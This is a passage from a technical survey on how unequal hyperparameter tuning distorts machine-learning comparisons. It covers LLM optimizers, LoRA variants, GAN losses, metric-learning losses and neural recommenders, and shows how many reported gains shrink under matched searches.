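| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 |
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3, at most 1.4 |
| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 on average |
| Cautious | 2 | under 1.2 on average |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant speedup |

Soap's published claim came closest to the measured value, and the Soap paper was one of the few that tuned AdamW separately. The Sophia paper also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data. According to Wen and colleagues, this made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it is with proper shuffling. So a careful search can still produce a weak baseline if there is an error elsewhere in the training code.

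Rankings also depended on when the optimizers were compared. Training usually ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, and during this phase the loss curves of different optimizers can cross more than once, so an optimizer that leads halfway through a run may finish behind. Rankings were also sensitive to changes in hyperparameters near the optimum. In one of the larger experiments, doubling Soap's learning rate erased its advantage over Mars.

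At 1.2 billion weights, NadamW, Muon and Soap all gave a speedup of about 1.1 times over AdamW. When trained on 193 billion tokens, the model using AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten standard benchmarks and the one using Muon averaged 67.0%, so Muon's remaining gain in loss did not raise the benchmark average.

The figure of 1.1 rests on less tuning than the others. Full searches at this size required too much compute, so Wen and colleagues fitted formulas to the best settings of smaller models and extrapolated. They checked the extrapolation with a full search for AdamW, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They report no such check for the newer optimizers, which might therefore have run with worse settings than the baseline. A large error seems unlikely for Muon, because only its learning rate needed to change with scale, compared with four hyperparameters for AdamW.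 The speedups had also begun to fall in the fully tuned experiments, from a maximum of 1.4 at 130 million weights to roughly 1.3 for larger models.

Whether the decline continues is much less certain. From 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with about 20 tokens per weight. Other groups have reported that Muon saves computation in large models, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large language model from China, trained it with a variant of Muon.

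Another 2025 benchmark, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisier gradients, which favours optimizers designed to reduce noise, so both rankings could be right for their own conditions.

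The winner can also depend on the measure of success. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) tuned AdamW, Lion and Sophia separately on models with 50 million weights, using a grid of 365 settings for each pairing of optimizer and network design. It then transferred the best settings to models with 2.7 billion weights, using a scaling method that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant as a network widens. All the differences between the optimizers were small. Sophia had the lowest loss overall, although AdamW did better when the models saw each text only once. Lion needed the least computing time, and AdamW gave the best benchmark results.

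### Muon at equal data and equal time

Counting tokens leaves out the time each optimizer takes per update. Wen and colleagues considered this acceptable because good implementations of matrix-based optimizers add less than 10% to the time of a training step. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, found a much larger overhead in small models and measured its effect on the ranking.

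Muon's extra work comes from how it updates a weight matrix. It starts from a running average of the gradients, M, which factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions of change and Σ holds their strengths. Muon moves the weights roughly along UVᵀ, so that weak directions get steps as large as strong ones. Approximating UVᵀ takes five rounds of matrix multiplication at every update.

Akhtar and colleagues trained two language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million weights, and trained an image classifier on each of two versions of a photograph collection. For each task, they tried 23 settings per optimizer with one seed, then reran each optimizer's best setting with five new seeds. With the same amount of data, Muon had a lower validation loss, averaged over the run, on every task, by 3.3% and 4.5% on the language models and by 17% and 22% on images. It also had the lower final test loss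 in all 20 pairs of runs.

At equal time, Muon kept its lead on images, but AdamW was ahead by 7.0% and 3.4% on the two language models. Muon's updates took between 56% and 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. On the language models, Muon processed less than half as many tokens per second as AdamW, and its gain per token was too small to make up for this. At the end of training, AdamW's lead on the larger language model was only 0.7%, and the confidence interval included zero.

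This setup was probably unfavourable to Muon in two ways. The language models processed only 4,096 tokens per update, about a hundredth of the smallest batch in Wen's study. Muon's matrix multiplications require the same amount of computation at any batch size, so they would make up a much smaller share of the total with larger batches. Akhtar and colleagues also chose all settings for their results at equal data. In a separate test with one seed, using three rounds of multiplication instead of five saved 22% of the training time and raised the average loss by only 0.7%. Tuning for speed might therefore have changed the result on language. Akhtar and colleagues do not extend their ranking by time to larger models.

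They also calculated how much worse the loss would be after a short search. With one setting drawn at random from the 23, Muon's expected loss was 13.7% worse than the best, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With five settings, the gaps were 1.7% and 0.4%. Muon was therefore harder to tune within these search spaces, though a few trials removed most of the difference.

### LoRA and its variants

Most users of language models adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheaper by freezing the original weights and training a small correction. If W is a frozen matrix with m rows and n columns, LoRA adds two thin matrices, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns. For an input x, the layer then computes

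output = Wx + γBAx

where γ is a scaling factor and r, the rank, is much smaller than m or n. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Training starts with B at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before.

Many papers have proposed improvements to LoRA. PiSSA starts A and B from the largest components of W, and its paper reported around 10% higher accuracy on school-level mathematics problems. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately, and its paper reported a 37.2% gain on commonsense questions. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such papers used a single learning rate. It compares LoRA with nine variants over learning rates spanning at least three orders of magnitude, with four values per order of magnitude. For some models it also varies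 the batch size, rank and length of training.

Their results for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, show how a fixed learning rate can determine which method performs best. The table gives accuracy on mathematics problems, averaged over three runs at a batch size of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
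| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA was 4.6 points better at the lowest of these rates and 4.3 points worse at the highest. When each method uses its own best rate, the two differ by 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs.

The methods need different learning rates because they start from points where the loss has different curvature. For a single weight θ with loss λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature, the gradient is λθ, so a step with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. The weight approaches the minimum only if η is below 2/λ. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. Ten times the curvature therefore requires roughly a tenth of the learning rate.

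Lee and colleagues estimated the largest curvature at the start of training on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. PiSSA's was about 10 times as high as LoRA's, and its best learning rate was 10 times lower. The two ratios matched less closely for two other variants, OLoRA and LoRA-GA, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but a best learning rate only about 18 times lower. This analysis covers only variants that change the starting values of A and B, so it does not explain methods such as DoRA, which change the calculation itself.

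All ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of each other on Qwen3-0.6B when each used its best learning rate. Lee and colleagues tested four of the variants on larger models. The best and worst of the four differed by 0.4 points on mathematics and 1.8 on programming for Llama-2-7B, and by 1.8 on mathematics for Llama-2-13B.

Some of the remaining differences varied with rank. On mathematics with Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA was up to 1.7 points worse than LoRA at ranks of 32 or below and 0.2 to 0.3 points better at ranks of 128 and 256. DoRA's largest advantage was 1.1 points, at rank 8. Gains of this size might matter to someone who has already chosen a rank, but they are far smaller than the published gains.

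*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion with 20 variants and more than 3,000 experiments. For mathematics and programming, it used Llama-3.1-8B with a rank of 8, whereas Lee and colleagues mostly used 128. At the lowest of eight learning rates, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and plain LoRA scored 52.8%. At the best rate for each method, the leading variant, LoRA+, scored 75.59% and LoRA 75.51%, a difference of one problem out of 1,319. The study used a single seed, so it cannot rank methods that score this close together, but it does show that an 11-point advantage can disappear when the learning rate changes.

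Plain LoRA also needs fewer computing resources. In tests by He and colleagues, the basic form of DoRA needed 75% more memory than LoRA. LoRAMoE, a variant that combines several adapters, took more than 36 hours for a job that LoRA finished in under five.

Neither study covers every advantage a variant might have. Lee and colleagues kept the learning rate schedule and adapter placement fixed, which could handicap a variant that needs different choices. They also did not test LoRA-One, whose paper reported a gain of about 2% even after a thorough learning rate search. Some variants may also better preserve what the model had already learned, which accuracy on the new task does not measure.

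### A gain that survived a matched search

Tuning can also reveal an advantage that poorly chosen settings had hidden. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, Han (2026) compared a transformer that reuses its weights with an ordinary four-layer transformer. Each had about 1.2 to 1.3 billion weights. An ordinary transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Han's model runs one block of weights 12 times and a second block after every third step.

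Han reports loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. In a comparison with fixed settings and three seeds, the ordinary transformer had a lower average loss than the new model (4.697 against 4.896). Han describes this as an equal-hyperparameter comparison, but the transformer's learning rate was 0.0001 and the new model's was 0.00004, which later proved far too low.

Han then tried eight settings for each model, combining four learning rates with two lengths of warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value. The new model's best loss was 4.308 and the transformer's was 4.543, equivalent to perplexities of about 74 and 94. In an earlier comparison with separately chosen settings, the new model had led by 0.278. The matched search reduced this lead to 0.235, so most of the gain remained.

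The new model's best learning rate, 0.00015, was the highest in its grid, and its best warm-up was the longer of the two, so a wider search might have lowered its loss further. The transformer's best learning rate lay inside its grid, and changing the warm-up made almost no difference there. The limited grid therefore probably understated the new model's lead.

The single seed is a more serious weakness. In the three-seed comparison, the standard deviations were below 0.01, which would make a gap of 0.235 very convincing. But the new model, in what appears to be the same configuration, scored 4.177 in another experiment in the paper and 4.308 in the search. That unexplained difference of 0.13 is more than half the gap. The result would be more reliable if Han reran both models at their best settings with several seeds.

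The two models also trained for the same number of steps, not the same amount of time. Han reports that each training step takes two to three times as long with the new design as with a transformer of equal size, so a transformer could have trained for at least 20,000 steps in the time the new model needed for 10,000. The new model also generated text about five times more slowly. Han did extend the training of a much larger 12-layer transformer, which reached 4.25 after 60,000 steps, while the new model reached 3.90 after 20,000. But Han trained the larger transformer at a learning rate of 0.00003, without a matched search. That rate was the worst of the four in the grid for the four-layer transformer, whose layers are the same width.

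The remaining gain is therefore per training step, and was measured at one model size on one dataset. As with Muon on small language models, it could disappear or reverse if the methods were compared at equal training time.

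## Image generation and image retrieval: loss functions after equal tuning

In the late 2010s, many papers on image generation and image retrieval proposed a new loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. One large rerun in each field then compared the competing losses after the same amount of tuning. Both sets of results contain sizeable differences between losses, although later authors have summarised them as showing that the losses perform alike.

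### How a GAN learns, and how researchers score it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real photographs and generated images, and estimates the probability D that an image is real. Training alternates between the two, so the discriminator gets better at detecting generated images as the generator learns to produce images that pass as real.

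The original GAN paper of 2014 proposed two losses for the generator, both based on D, the probability the discriminator assigns to an image being real. The minimax loss is the average of ln(1 − D) over the generated images, and the non-saturating loss is the average of −ln D. Minimising either loss raises D, but they differ in how strongly they correct a poor generator. The discriminator computes D from a raw score a, as D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the slope of the loss with respect to a has size D for the minimax loss and 1 − D for the non-saturating loss. When the generator is so poor that the discriminator gives a fake only a 1% chance of being real, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99, so the non-saturating loss gives a signal 99 times as strong.

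The later Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) changed the loss further by letting the discriminator output any number instead of a probability. The generator is trained to raise the average output for its images. This works only if the output doesn't change too steeply between similar images, so WGAN limits the discriminator's weights to a small range. WGAN-GP replaces that limit with a gradient penalty added to the loss, λ(s − 1)², where s is the steepness of the discriminator's output and λ is a hyperparameter.

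Researchers usually score the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better. They pass real and generated images through Inception, a network already trained to classify photographs, which converts each image into a list of numbers. They then compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g):

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

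Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each image is represented by one number, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A generator that makes unrealistic images gets a poor score, and so does one that makes the same good image repeatedly. But a program that returned stored training images would score almost perfectly.

### Seven losses on one architecture

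Lucic and colleagues compared seven GAN losses: WGAN, WGAN-GP, LSGAN, DRAGAN, BEGAN and the two original GAN losses. All used the same network design except BEGAN, which requires a discriminator that reconstructs images. The four datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

For each loss and dataset, "Are GANs Created Equal?" tested 100 random settings. The settings varied in learning rate, optimizer momentum, use of batch normalisation (which rescales a network's internal values across each batch), number of discriminator updates per generator update, and any hyperparameters specific to the loss. The study then retrained the best setting 50 times with new seeds. Repeating all of this would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor of the time.

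The search lowered WGAN's FID on CIFAR-10 from 154.5 at its recommended settings to an average of 55.2, and on CelebA from 97.9 to an average of 41.3. The 57-point improvement on CelebA is larger than the 36-point gap between the best and worst tuned GANs on that dataset. Part of the improvement is probably due to the change of network, since none of the losses had been designed for the network used in the study.

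Lucic and colleagues also repeatedly resampled the 100 recorded runs to estimate the best FID a team could expect from each budget up to 100 settings. This approximates the best-of-k calculation described earlier. At small budgets, the losses' curves were too close together, relative to their uncertainty, to rank reliably. Over much of the range, a loss with a worse curve could beat one with a better curve if it had a larger budget.

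The losses also differed in how easy they were to tune. In a second experiment, the team used the results on Fashion-MNIST to narrow the search ranges, then drew 50 settings from them for each dataset. The narrowed ranges worked well on the other datasets for the non-saturating loss but less well for WGAN.

### No consistent winner does not mean equality

The table shows the average FID over the reruns of each loss's best setting.

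| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 9.8 | 29.6 | 72.7 | 65.6 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 | 30.7 | 87.1 | 53.9 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 | 22.9 | 71.4 | 38.9 |

WGAN-GP's results fit the published conclusion that no loss consistently beat the non-saturating one. It did far better than the non-saturating loss on faces (30.0 against 55.0) and far worse on digits (20.3 against 6.8). On faces, the standard deviations between runs were 1.0 and 3.3, so random variation between the final runs cannot explain the 25-point gap.

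"No loss wins everywhere" means only that, for each loss, another does as well or better on at least one dataset. "All losses are equal" is a much stronger claim, because it requires the differences on every dataset to be too small to matter. The WGAN-GP results are consistent with the first claim but contradict the second. WGAN-GP is the best choice for generating faces with this network, even though it does poorly on digits.

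WGAN's results are harder to reconcile with the published conclusion, because at these settings its average is lower (better) than the non-saturating loss's on all four datasets. The 0.1 difference on MNIST could easily be chance. The other three differences are 5.0, 3.3 and 13.7 points, and with about 50 runs per average, each is more than seven times its standard error.

The table is better evidence for preferring WGAN than for treating the losses as interchangeable. It doesn't prove that WGAN is the better loss, because another draw of 100 settings might have included a better one for the non-saturating loss. The averages also leave out outlying runs, some of which were training failures.

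Some of the same researchers later described the result more strongly in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (Kurach, Lucic and colleagues, 2019), writing that the earlier study had found no statistically significant difference between the newer models and the non-saturating GAN. The table contradicts this, at least for the settings the search selected. The original paper was more careful and said some models might significantly outperform others under conditions it had not explored.

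The scores are also somewhat too good. Lucic and colleagues computed the FID against test images every five passes through the training data and kept the best value from each run. They then chose the best setting by the same measure, without a separate validation set. They did this for every loss, so the ranking is probably less distorted than the absolute scores. But keeping the best value from a run helps most when scores fluctuate, so it may have favoured the less stable losses.

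The ranking also depends on the measure. Because FID cannot detect a generator that copies its training images, the team built a dataset of grey triangles, for which they could calculate how far any image was from the nearest true triangle. They scored each model on how many of its images were close to real triangles and how many real triangles it could reproduce. The non-saturating loss and WGAN did well, but BEGAN did poorly despite having the second-best FID on faces.

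### What improved image generation after 2018

The group's second study looked at parts of a GAN other than the loss. Kurach and colleagues compared ways of keeping the discriminator stable, using larger networks and harder datasets, including bedroom photographs and faces at higher resolution. They tried 24 settings from published work, training each with five seeds, and up to 240 more that a Bayesian search chose based on earlier results.

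Spectral normalisation consistently improved image quality. It divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch its input. The gradient penalty from WGAN-GP sometimes helped, but took more tuning. In one comparison, getting below an FID of 100 took at least six settings with the gradient penalty, while two were enough with spectral normalisation. Kurach and colleagues recommended spectral normalisation with the 2014 non-saturating loss as the default for a limited budget. The fixed training length may have put the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, since a separate test suggested that models using it would have kept improving with longer training.

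Equal tuning therefore did not make every innovation disappear. Spectral normalisation kept its advantage across losses and on two network designs.

The larger gains since then have come mainly from changes to networks, more computation and a different kind of generator. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) lists CIFAR-10 scores for several generations of models. BigGAN, a GAN designed for training at large scale, scored 14.73 using the hinge loss, which had performed about as well as the non-saturating loss in tests by Kurach and colleagues. DDPM, an early diffusion model, scored 3.21. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, so DDPM needs 1,000 passes through its network per image, while a GAN needs one. The paper's new GAN, R3GAN, scored 1.96.

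These figures are not directly comparable with WGAN's 55.2 in the earlier study. Under that study's FID calculation, even real training images scored 5.19 against the test images, so the newer papers must compute FID differently. Some newer models also receive the label of the object they should draw. But these differences are too small to explain a drop from 55 to 2, and no choice among the seven losses produced a drop close to that size.

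Huang and colleagues also measured how much each part of R3GAN contributed. They started from StyleGAN2, a leading GAN from 2020, and trained each version on photographs of faces until the discriminator had seen 5 million real images.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
| With a new loss | 11.65 |
| With a residual network | 9.95 |
| With wider, more modern network blocks | 7.05 |

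The new loss lowered FID by 0.8 points, and the changes to the network lowered it by another 4.6. Huang and colleagues argue that the modern network depends on the new loss. If so, this split understates the loss's importance. In a small test on images of three stacked digits, training collapsed when they penalised steepness only on real images, but was stable when they also penalised it on generated ones. With both penalties, the model trained with the standard loss generated 693 of the 1,000 possible digit combinations, and the model trained with the new loss generated all 1,000. No version in the table combines the modern network with the old loss, so the comparison does not show how much of the 4.6-point improvement the network changes would have achieved with the old loss.

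The paper's main result is that, after full training, R3GAN scored 2.75 on the faces and StyleGAN2 scored 3.78. The versions in the table mostly inherited StyleGAN2's hyperparameters, but the authors tuned R3GAN for the final comparison, so some of its one-point lead may come from tuning. They also had not tested R3GAN on high-resolution images of general subjects or on generating images from text.

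### Losses for image retrieval

The same questions about losses arose in metric learning, which trains a network to convert each image into a point in space, called its embedding, so that similar images are close together. The two classic losses depend on the distances between these points.

The contrastive loss works on pairs of images. Let d_p be the distance between two images of the same class and d_n the distance between two images of different classes. With [x]₊ meaning x if it is positive and zero otherwise, the loss is

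L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

The contrastive loss pulls matching images together until they are within m_pos of each other, and pushes non-matching ones apart until they are at least m_neg apart. Both thresholds are hyperparameters.

The triplet loss compares an image, the anchor, with one image of its own class and one of another class. If d_ap and d_an are the distances from the anchor to each, the loss is

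L = [d_ap − d_an + m]₊

The triplet loss requires only that an image be closer to a matching image than to a non-matching one by at least a margin m. Suppose two photographs of blackbirds are 0.5 apart, and the first is 0.7 from a photograph of a crow. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is zero, so these three images give training nothing to correct. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.8, so training keeps adjusting the distances even though the blackbirds are already closer to each other than the first is to the crow.

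In theory, the triplet loss is more flexible, because it doesn't apply the same fixed distances to species that vary a lot and species that hardly vary. Some later losses refined these two formulas. Others, known as classification losses, learn a reference point for each class and pull images towards the one for their own class.

### Fourteen methods with the same search

Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, and one of them again with a miner, which picks the most informative pairs in each batch. The datasets were CUB200 (birds), Cars196 (cars) and Stanford Online Products (items for sale). All methods used the same pretrained network, image cropping and optimizer.

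For each method and dataset, the team used Bayesian search to try 50 settings of the loss's own hyperparameters. They divided the training classes into four groups and tested each setting by training on three groups and validating on the fourth, until each group had been used for validation. Each search took 200 training runs. They then did ten final runs with the best setting and measured the results on classes not used in the search.

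The main measure was mean average precision at R (MAP@R), where R is the number of other images of the right class in the database. For each correct image among the R nearest, the calculation uses the share of images up to that position that are correct. The score is the sum of these shares divided by R. If R is 10 and only the first and tenth images are correct, the score is (1 + 2/10)/10, or 12%. If only the first and second are correct, it is 20%. Most papers measured whether the single nearest image is correct, which gives 100% in both cases. Another common measure, normalised mutual information, was even less helpful on the products dataset, where a network with random weights scored 81.2 out of 100.

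| Dataset | Before training | Triplet (2006) | Contrastive (2006) | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 (CosFace, 2018) |
| Cars196 | 5.9 | 23.0 | 24.9 | 28.1 (Multi-Similarity, 2019) |
| Stanford Online Products | 23.4 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 47.4 (ArcFace, 2019) |

On the birds dataset, the gap between the contrastive loss and the best method was within the margin of error. On the cars and products datasets, the gap was about 3 points, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. By the more common measure, the contrastive loss was the best method on birds, and the best newer method beat it by less than 5% in relative terms on the other two datasets. The gains of more than 100% that many papers had reported therefore disappeared on birds and shrank to a small fraction on cars and products.

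As with WGAN, a few methods at least matched the baseline on every dataset. CosFace and SoftTriple matched the contrastive loss on birds and beat it by 2 to 3 points on the other two datasets. CosFace and ArcFace came from face recognition, and metric-learning papers had generally left them out of their tables, so the field had omitted some of its strongest methods as well as running its old baselines badly.

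These differences depend partly on how the embeddings are combined. The scores above come from joining the outputs of the four cross-validation networks. When Musgrave and colleagues scored the networks separately, ArcFace's lead over the contrastive loss on cars disappeared, and CosFace's lead on products fell from 2.5 points to 0.3.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, use this rerun as an example of the harm done by poor evaluation. They write that researchers misdirected more than four years of effort, and that practitioners wasted time on complicated losses when the simplest would probably have served them well. Starting with the simplest loss is fair advice for many uses. However, although the average progress was small, the best losses did improve results on two of the three datasets, so their statement that the rerun shows no real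 progress goes too far.

### Why the old losses had looked so weak

The 2016 paper that seems to be the source of some of the low baseline scores also introduced a method of its own, the lifted structure loss. According to Musgrave and colleagues, its implementation of the contrastive loss used only N/2 pairs from a batch of N images, and its triplet loss used only N/3 triplets. The rerun's batches had four images from each of eight classes, which gives 496 possible pairs and 2,688 possible triplets. The 2016 approach would have used 16 of those pairs and about 10 of those triplets, so the network would have learned very little from each batch.

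The 2016 implementation also set the triplet margin to 1. Musgrave and colleagues published tuned values of 0.10 for birds, 0.12 for cars and 0.05 for products. All embeddings in their experiments have length 1, so no two points can be more than 2 apart, which makes a margin of 1 very demanding.

An earlier re-evaluation, *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (Fehérvári, Ravichandran and Appalaraju, 2019), retrained several methods under common conditions and found that some published scores were outdated. On one benchmark, the nearest image was correct 65.3% of the time with the lifted structure loss, compared with a reported 49.2%. A version of the triplet loss rose from 51.5% to 60.9%, while N-pairs stayed at 71%. Because the correction differed between baselines, it could change their order.

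Unequal networks, described earlier, further distorted the comparisons. Mucsányi and colleagues cite the 2017 paper on the margin loss, in which only the new loss used ResNet50. On the products dataset, the nearest image was correct 72.7% of the time with the margin loss and 66.7% with a triplet loss. The ranking reversed when Musgrave and colleagues gave both losses the same network, with the triplet loss scoring 72.7% and the margin loss 71.0%.

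However, the 2017 paper also proposed a new miner, a method for choosing which pairs to train on, and the rerun tested the margin loss without one. The triplet loss in the 2017 table had also used a miner. The rerun therefore shows that the margin loss alone gives no advantage over the triplet loss under these conditions, but it does not test the full method the paper proposed.

### Did the fixed batch size decide the ranking?

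In the metric-learning rerun, Musgrave and colleagues searched only over the hyperparameters of each loss. Every run used a batch of 32 images and a learning rate of 0.000001 for the network, so the study was an equal-settings comparison in these two respects.

The fixed batch size put at least one method at a disadvantage. FastAP is a loss function designed to improve the ranking of images within each batch. In a batch with four images per class, each image has only three matches to rank. FastAP scored 23.5 on birds, 3 points below the contrastive loss. When the team repeated the bird experiments with 256 images per batch, FastAP caught up with the other methods, whose results stayed roughly the same. Cakir, He and colleagues (2019), who developed FastAP, had reported that it learned faster with larger batches.

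The repeat with larger batches offers limited reassurance because it used birds, which may be the dataset on which batch size matters least. Wang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Similarity Loss with General Pair Weighting for Deep Metric Learning*, tested their loss at several batch sizes. On birds, the share of images whose nearest match was correct stayed between 64.6% and 65.7% for batches of 20 to 240. On products, it rose from 71.4% with a batch of 20 to 77.6% with 320 and 78.4% with 1,000.

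The products dataset has more than 11,000 training classes, most of them easy to tell apart. Wang and colleagues found that with a batch of 20, their miner found no informative pairs in over 20% of training steps. A batch of 32 could therefore have put pair-based losses at a serious disadvantage on products. The birds all look fairly similar, so even a small batch of them contains useful comparisons.

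Later experiments support this explanation. In *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025) did tens of thousands of training runs with DINOv2, a newer pretrained network. They first searched over learning rates for 34 losses, then studied the best 12 in detail, averaging results over three seeds. Classification losses did better with small batches, but losses based on pairs or triplets overtook them at batch sizes of about 256 to 512. On birds and cars, the choice of loss made little difference and the results were noisy.

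The earlier results on products fit this pattern closely. With a batch size of 32, the five classification losses ranked first through fifth, and the contrastive loss, which works on pairs, was 3 points behind the leader. Larger batches might shrink or reverse that gap. If so, the fixed batch size put the old baseline at a disadvantage, and the rerun overstated what the newer losses achieved on this dataset. Nobody has yet repeated the full search at both batch sizes.

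Other losses are hard to sort into two groups. The loss proposed in *Proxy Anchor Loss for Deep Metric Learning* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) learns a reference point for each class but still worked best with batches of 300 or more. Fehérvári and colleagues found that most losses improved as batches grew from 2 to 128, but the margin loss got worse above 32. A fair comparison would therefore require tuning the batch size for each loss or reporting results for several sizes.

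The fixed learning rate is easier to defend. Berton and colleagues found that 0.000001, the value used in the earlier rerun, worked well on average for the network, although they used a different network and optimizer. A bad learning rate ruined the results. Classification losses also have their own weights, and the best learning rate for these was about 1, a million times higher. Using the network's rate for them often lowered MAP@R by more than 10%. The 2020 rerun avoided this mistake by tuning the second rate separately. But a rate that works well on average can still be wrong for a particular loss, just as PiSSA needed a different rate from other LoRA variants.

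### How later researchers responded

The researchers whose losses were rerun do not appear to have published a direct reply, but some who proposed later methods responded to the criticism. In *Learning Intra-Batch Connections for Deep Metric Learning*, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2021) added an appendix with results for hyperparameters chosen without the test set, following the 2020 procedure. In *Deep Relational Metric Learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that readers could question their conclusions because the standard procedure has no validation set and uses an uninformative measure. They also added results under the stricter procedure.

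Both papers used the stricter evaluation in addition to the standard one. This made their scores comparable with those in older published tables, but it also kept those tables in use.

The pretrained network now matters more than most choices of loss. Berton and colleagues found that, on the bird dataset, DINOv2 without further training did about as well as the versions they had trained with metric-learning losses. A benchmark like this can no longer show whether one loss is better than another. Training still helped a great deal on the other three datasets.

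Recent proposals also change several of these factors together. In *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning*, Patel, Tolias and Matas (2024) study the loss, a method of blending training examples, and the choice of pretrained network. Their loss approximates the retrieval score, and they train with batches nearly as large as the whole training set. To credit a gain to such a loss, researchers would need to test the contrastive loss with the same pretrained network and equally large batches.

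## Recommender systems: neural models against retuned simple methods

Retuning only the baselines takes few resources, which allowed Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues to test twelve neural recommender systems on their original data. They ran a new hyperparameter search for only one of the neural models, and later studies help show how much the missing searches matter.

### The task and the simple methods

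A top-n recommender picks a short list of items for each user, such as ten films. Its data are usually a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the user watched, bought or saved the item. To test a method, researchers hide some of each user's items and check how high the method ranks them. When they hide one item per user, the hit rate at 10 is the share of users whose hidden item appears in the top ten. NDCG gives more credit for higher positions. A single hidden item at rank r scores 1/log₂(r + 1), so first place scores 1 and tenth place about 0.29.

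The simplest method recommends the most popular items to everyone. Item-based nearest neighbours recommends items similar to those the user already has, where two items are similar if many of the same people chose both:

similarity = users with both / (√(users with the first) × √(users with the second) + h)

The constant h, called the shrink term, is a hyperparameter. If h is 0, two films with 100 viewers each and 50 in common have a similarity of 0.5, while two obscure films that share their only viewer have a similarity of 1. Setting h to 50 changes these values to 0.33 and 0.02, so the obscure pair no longer scores higher. A researcher who leaves h at 0 may therefore get a much weaker baseline.

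Matrix factorization learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item. It scores an item for a user by multiplying their two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which is the dot product. Linear models such as SLIM and EASE learn a weight for every pair of items. They score an item for a user by adding its weights with the items the user already has.

### Twelve neural models on their own data

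Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched the 2015–2018 proceedings of six conferences and found 26 papers that proposed a neural method for top-n recommendation and reported a ranking measure. They kept the 12 for which they had working code from the authors and could obtain or reconstruct at least one of the paper's datasets, including its split into training and test data. They received no reply to their emails about 10 of the other 14.

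For each baseline, the first 15 of the 50 trials on a dataset used random settings, and a Bayesian search chose the settings for the other 35. In total the study fitted 41,000 models, which took the equivalent of 253 days on one machine.

Simple, long-known methods such as nearest neighbours beat 8 of the 12 neural models. Once the comparison included established linear and factorization models, only one neural model clearly beat the baselines, and only on one dataset. An earlier version of the study, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019), covered 18 papers and reproduced 7, with 35 trials per baseline. Simple methods often beat 6 of those 7.

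Some of the reversals were large. Collaborative Deep Learning (CDL), from 2015, recommends scientific articles by combining their content with users' saved libraries. On a dataset with ten saved articles per user, CDL's top 50 recommendations included 5.8% of the hidden articles. A nearest-neighbour method that used only the articles' content found 19.9%. A 2017 paper used CDL as its main baseline and reported an improvement. Its model did beat CDL, but it found only 8.1% of the hidden articles, less than half the nearest-neighbour method's share.

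### One model through the procedure

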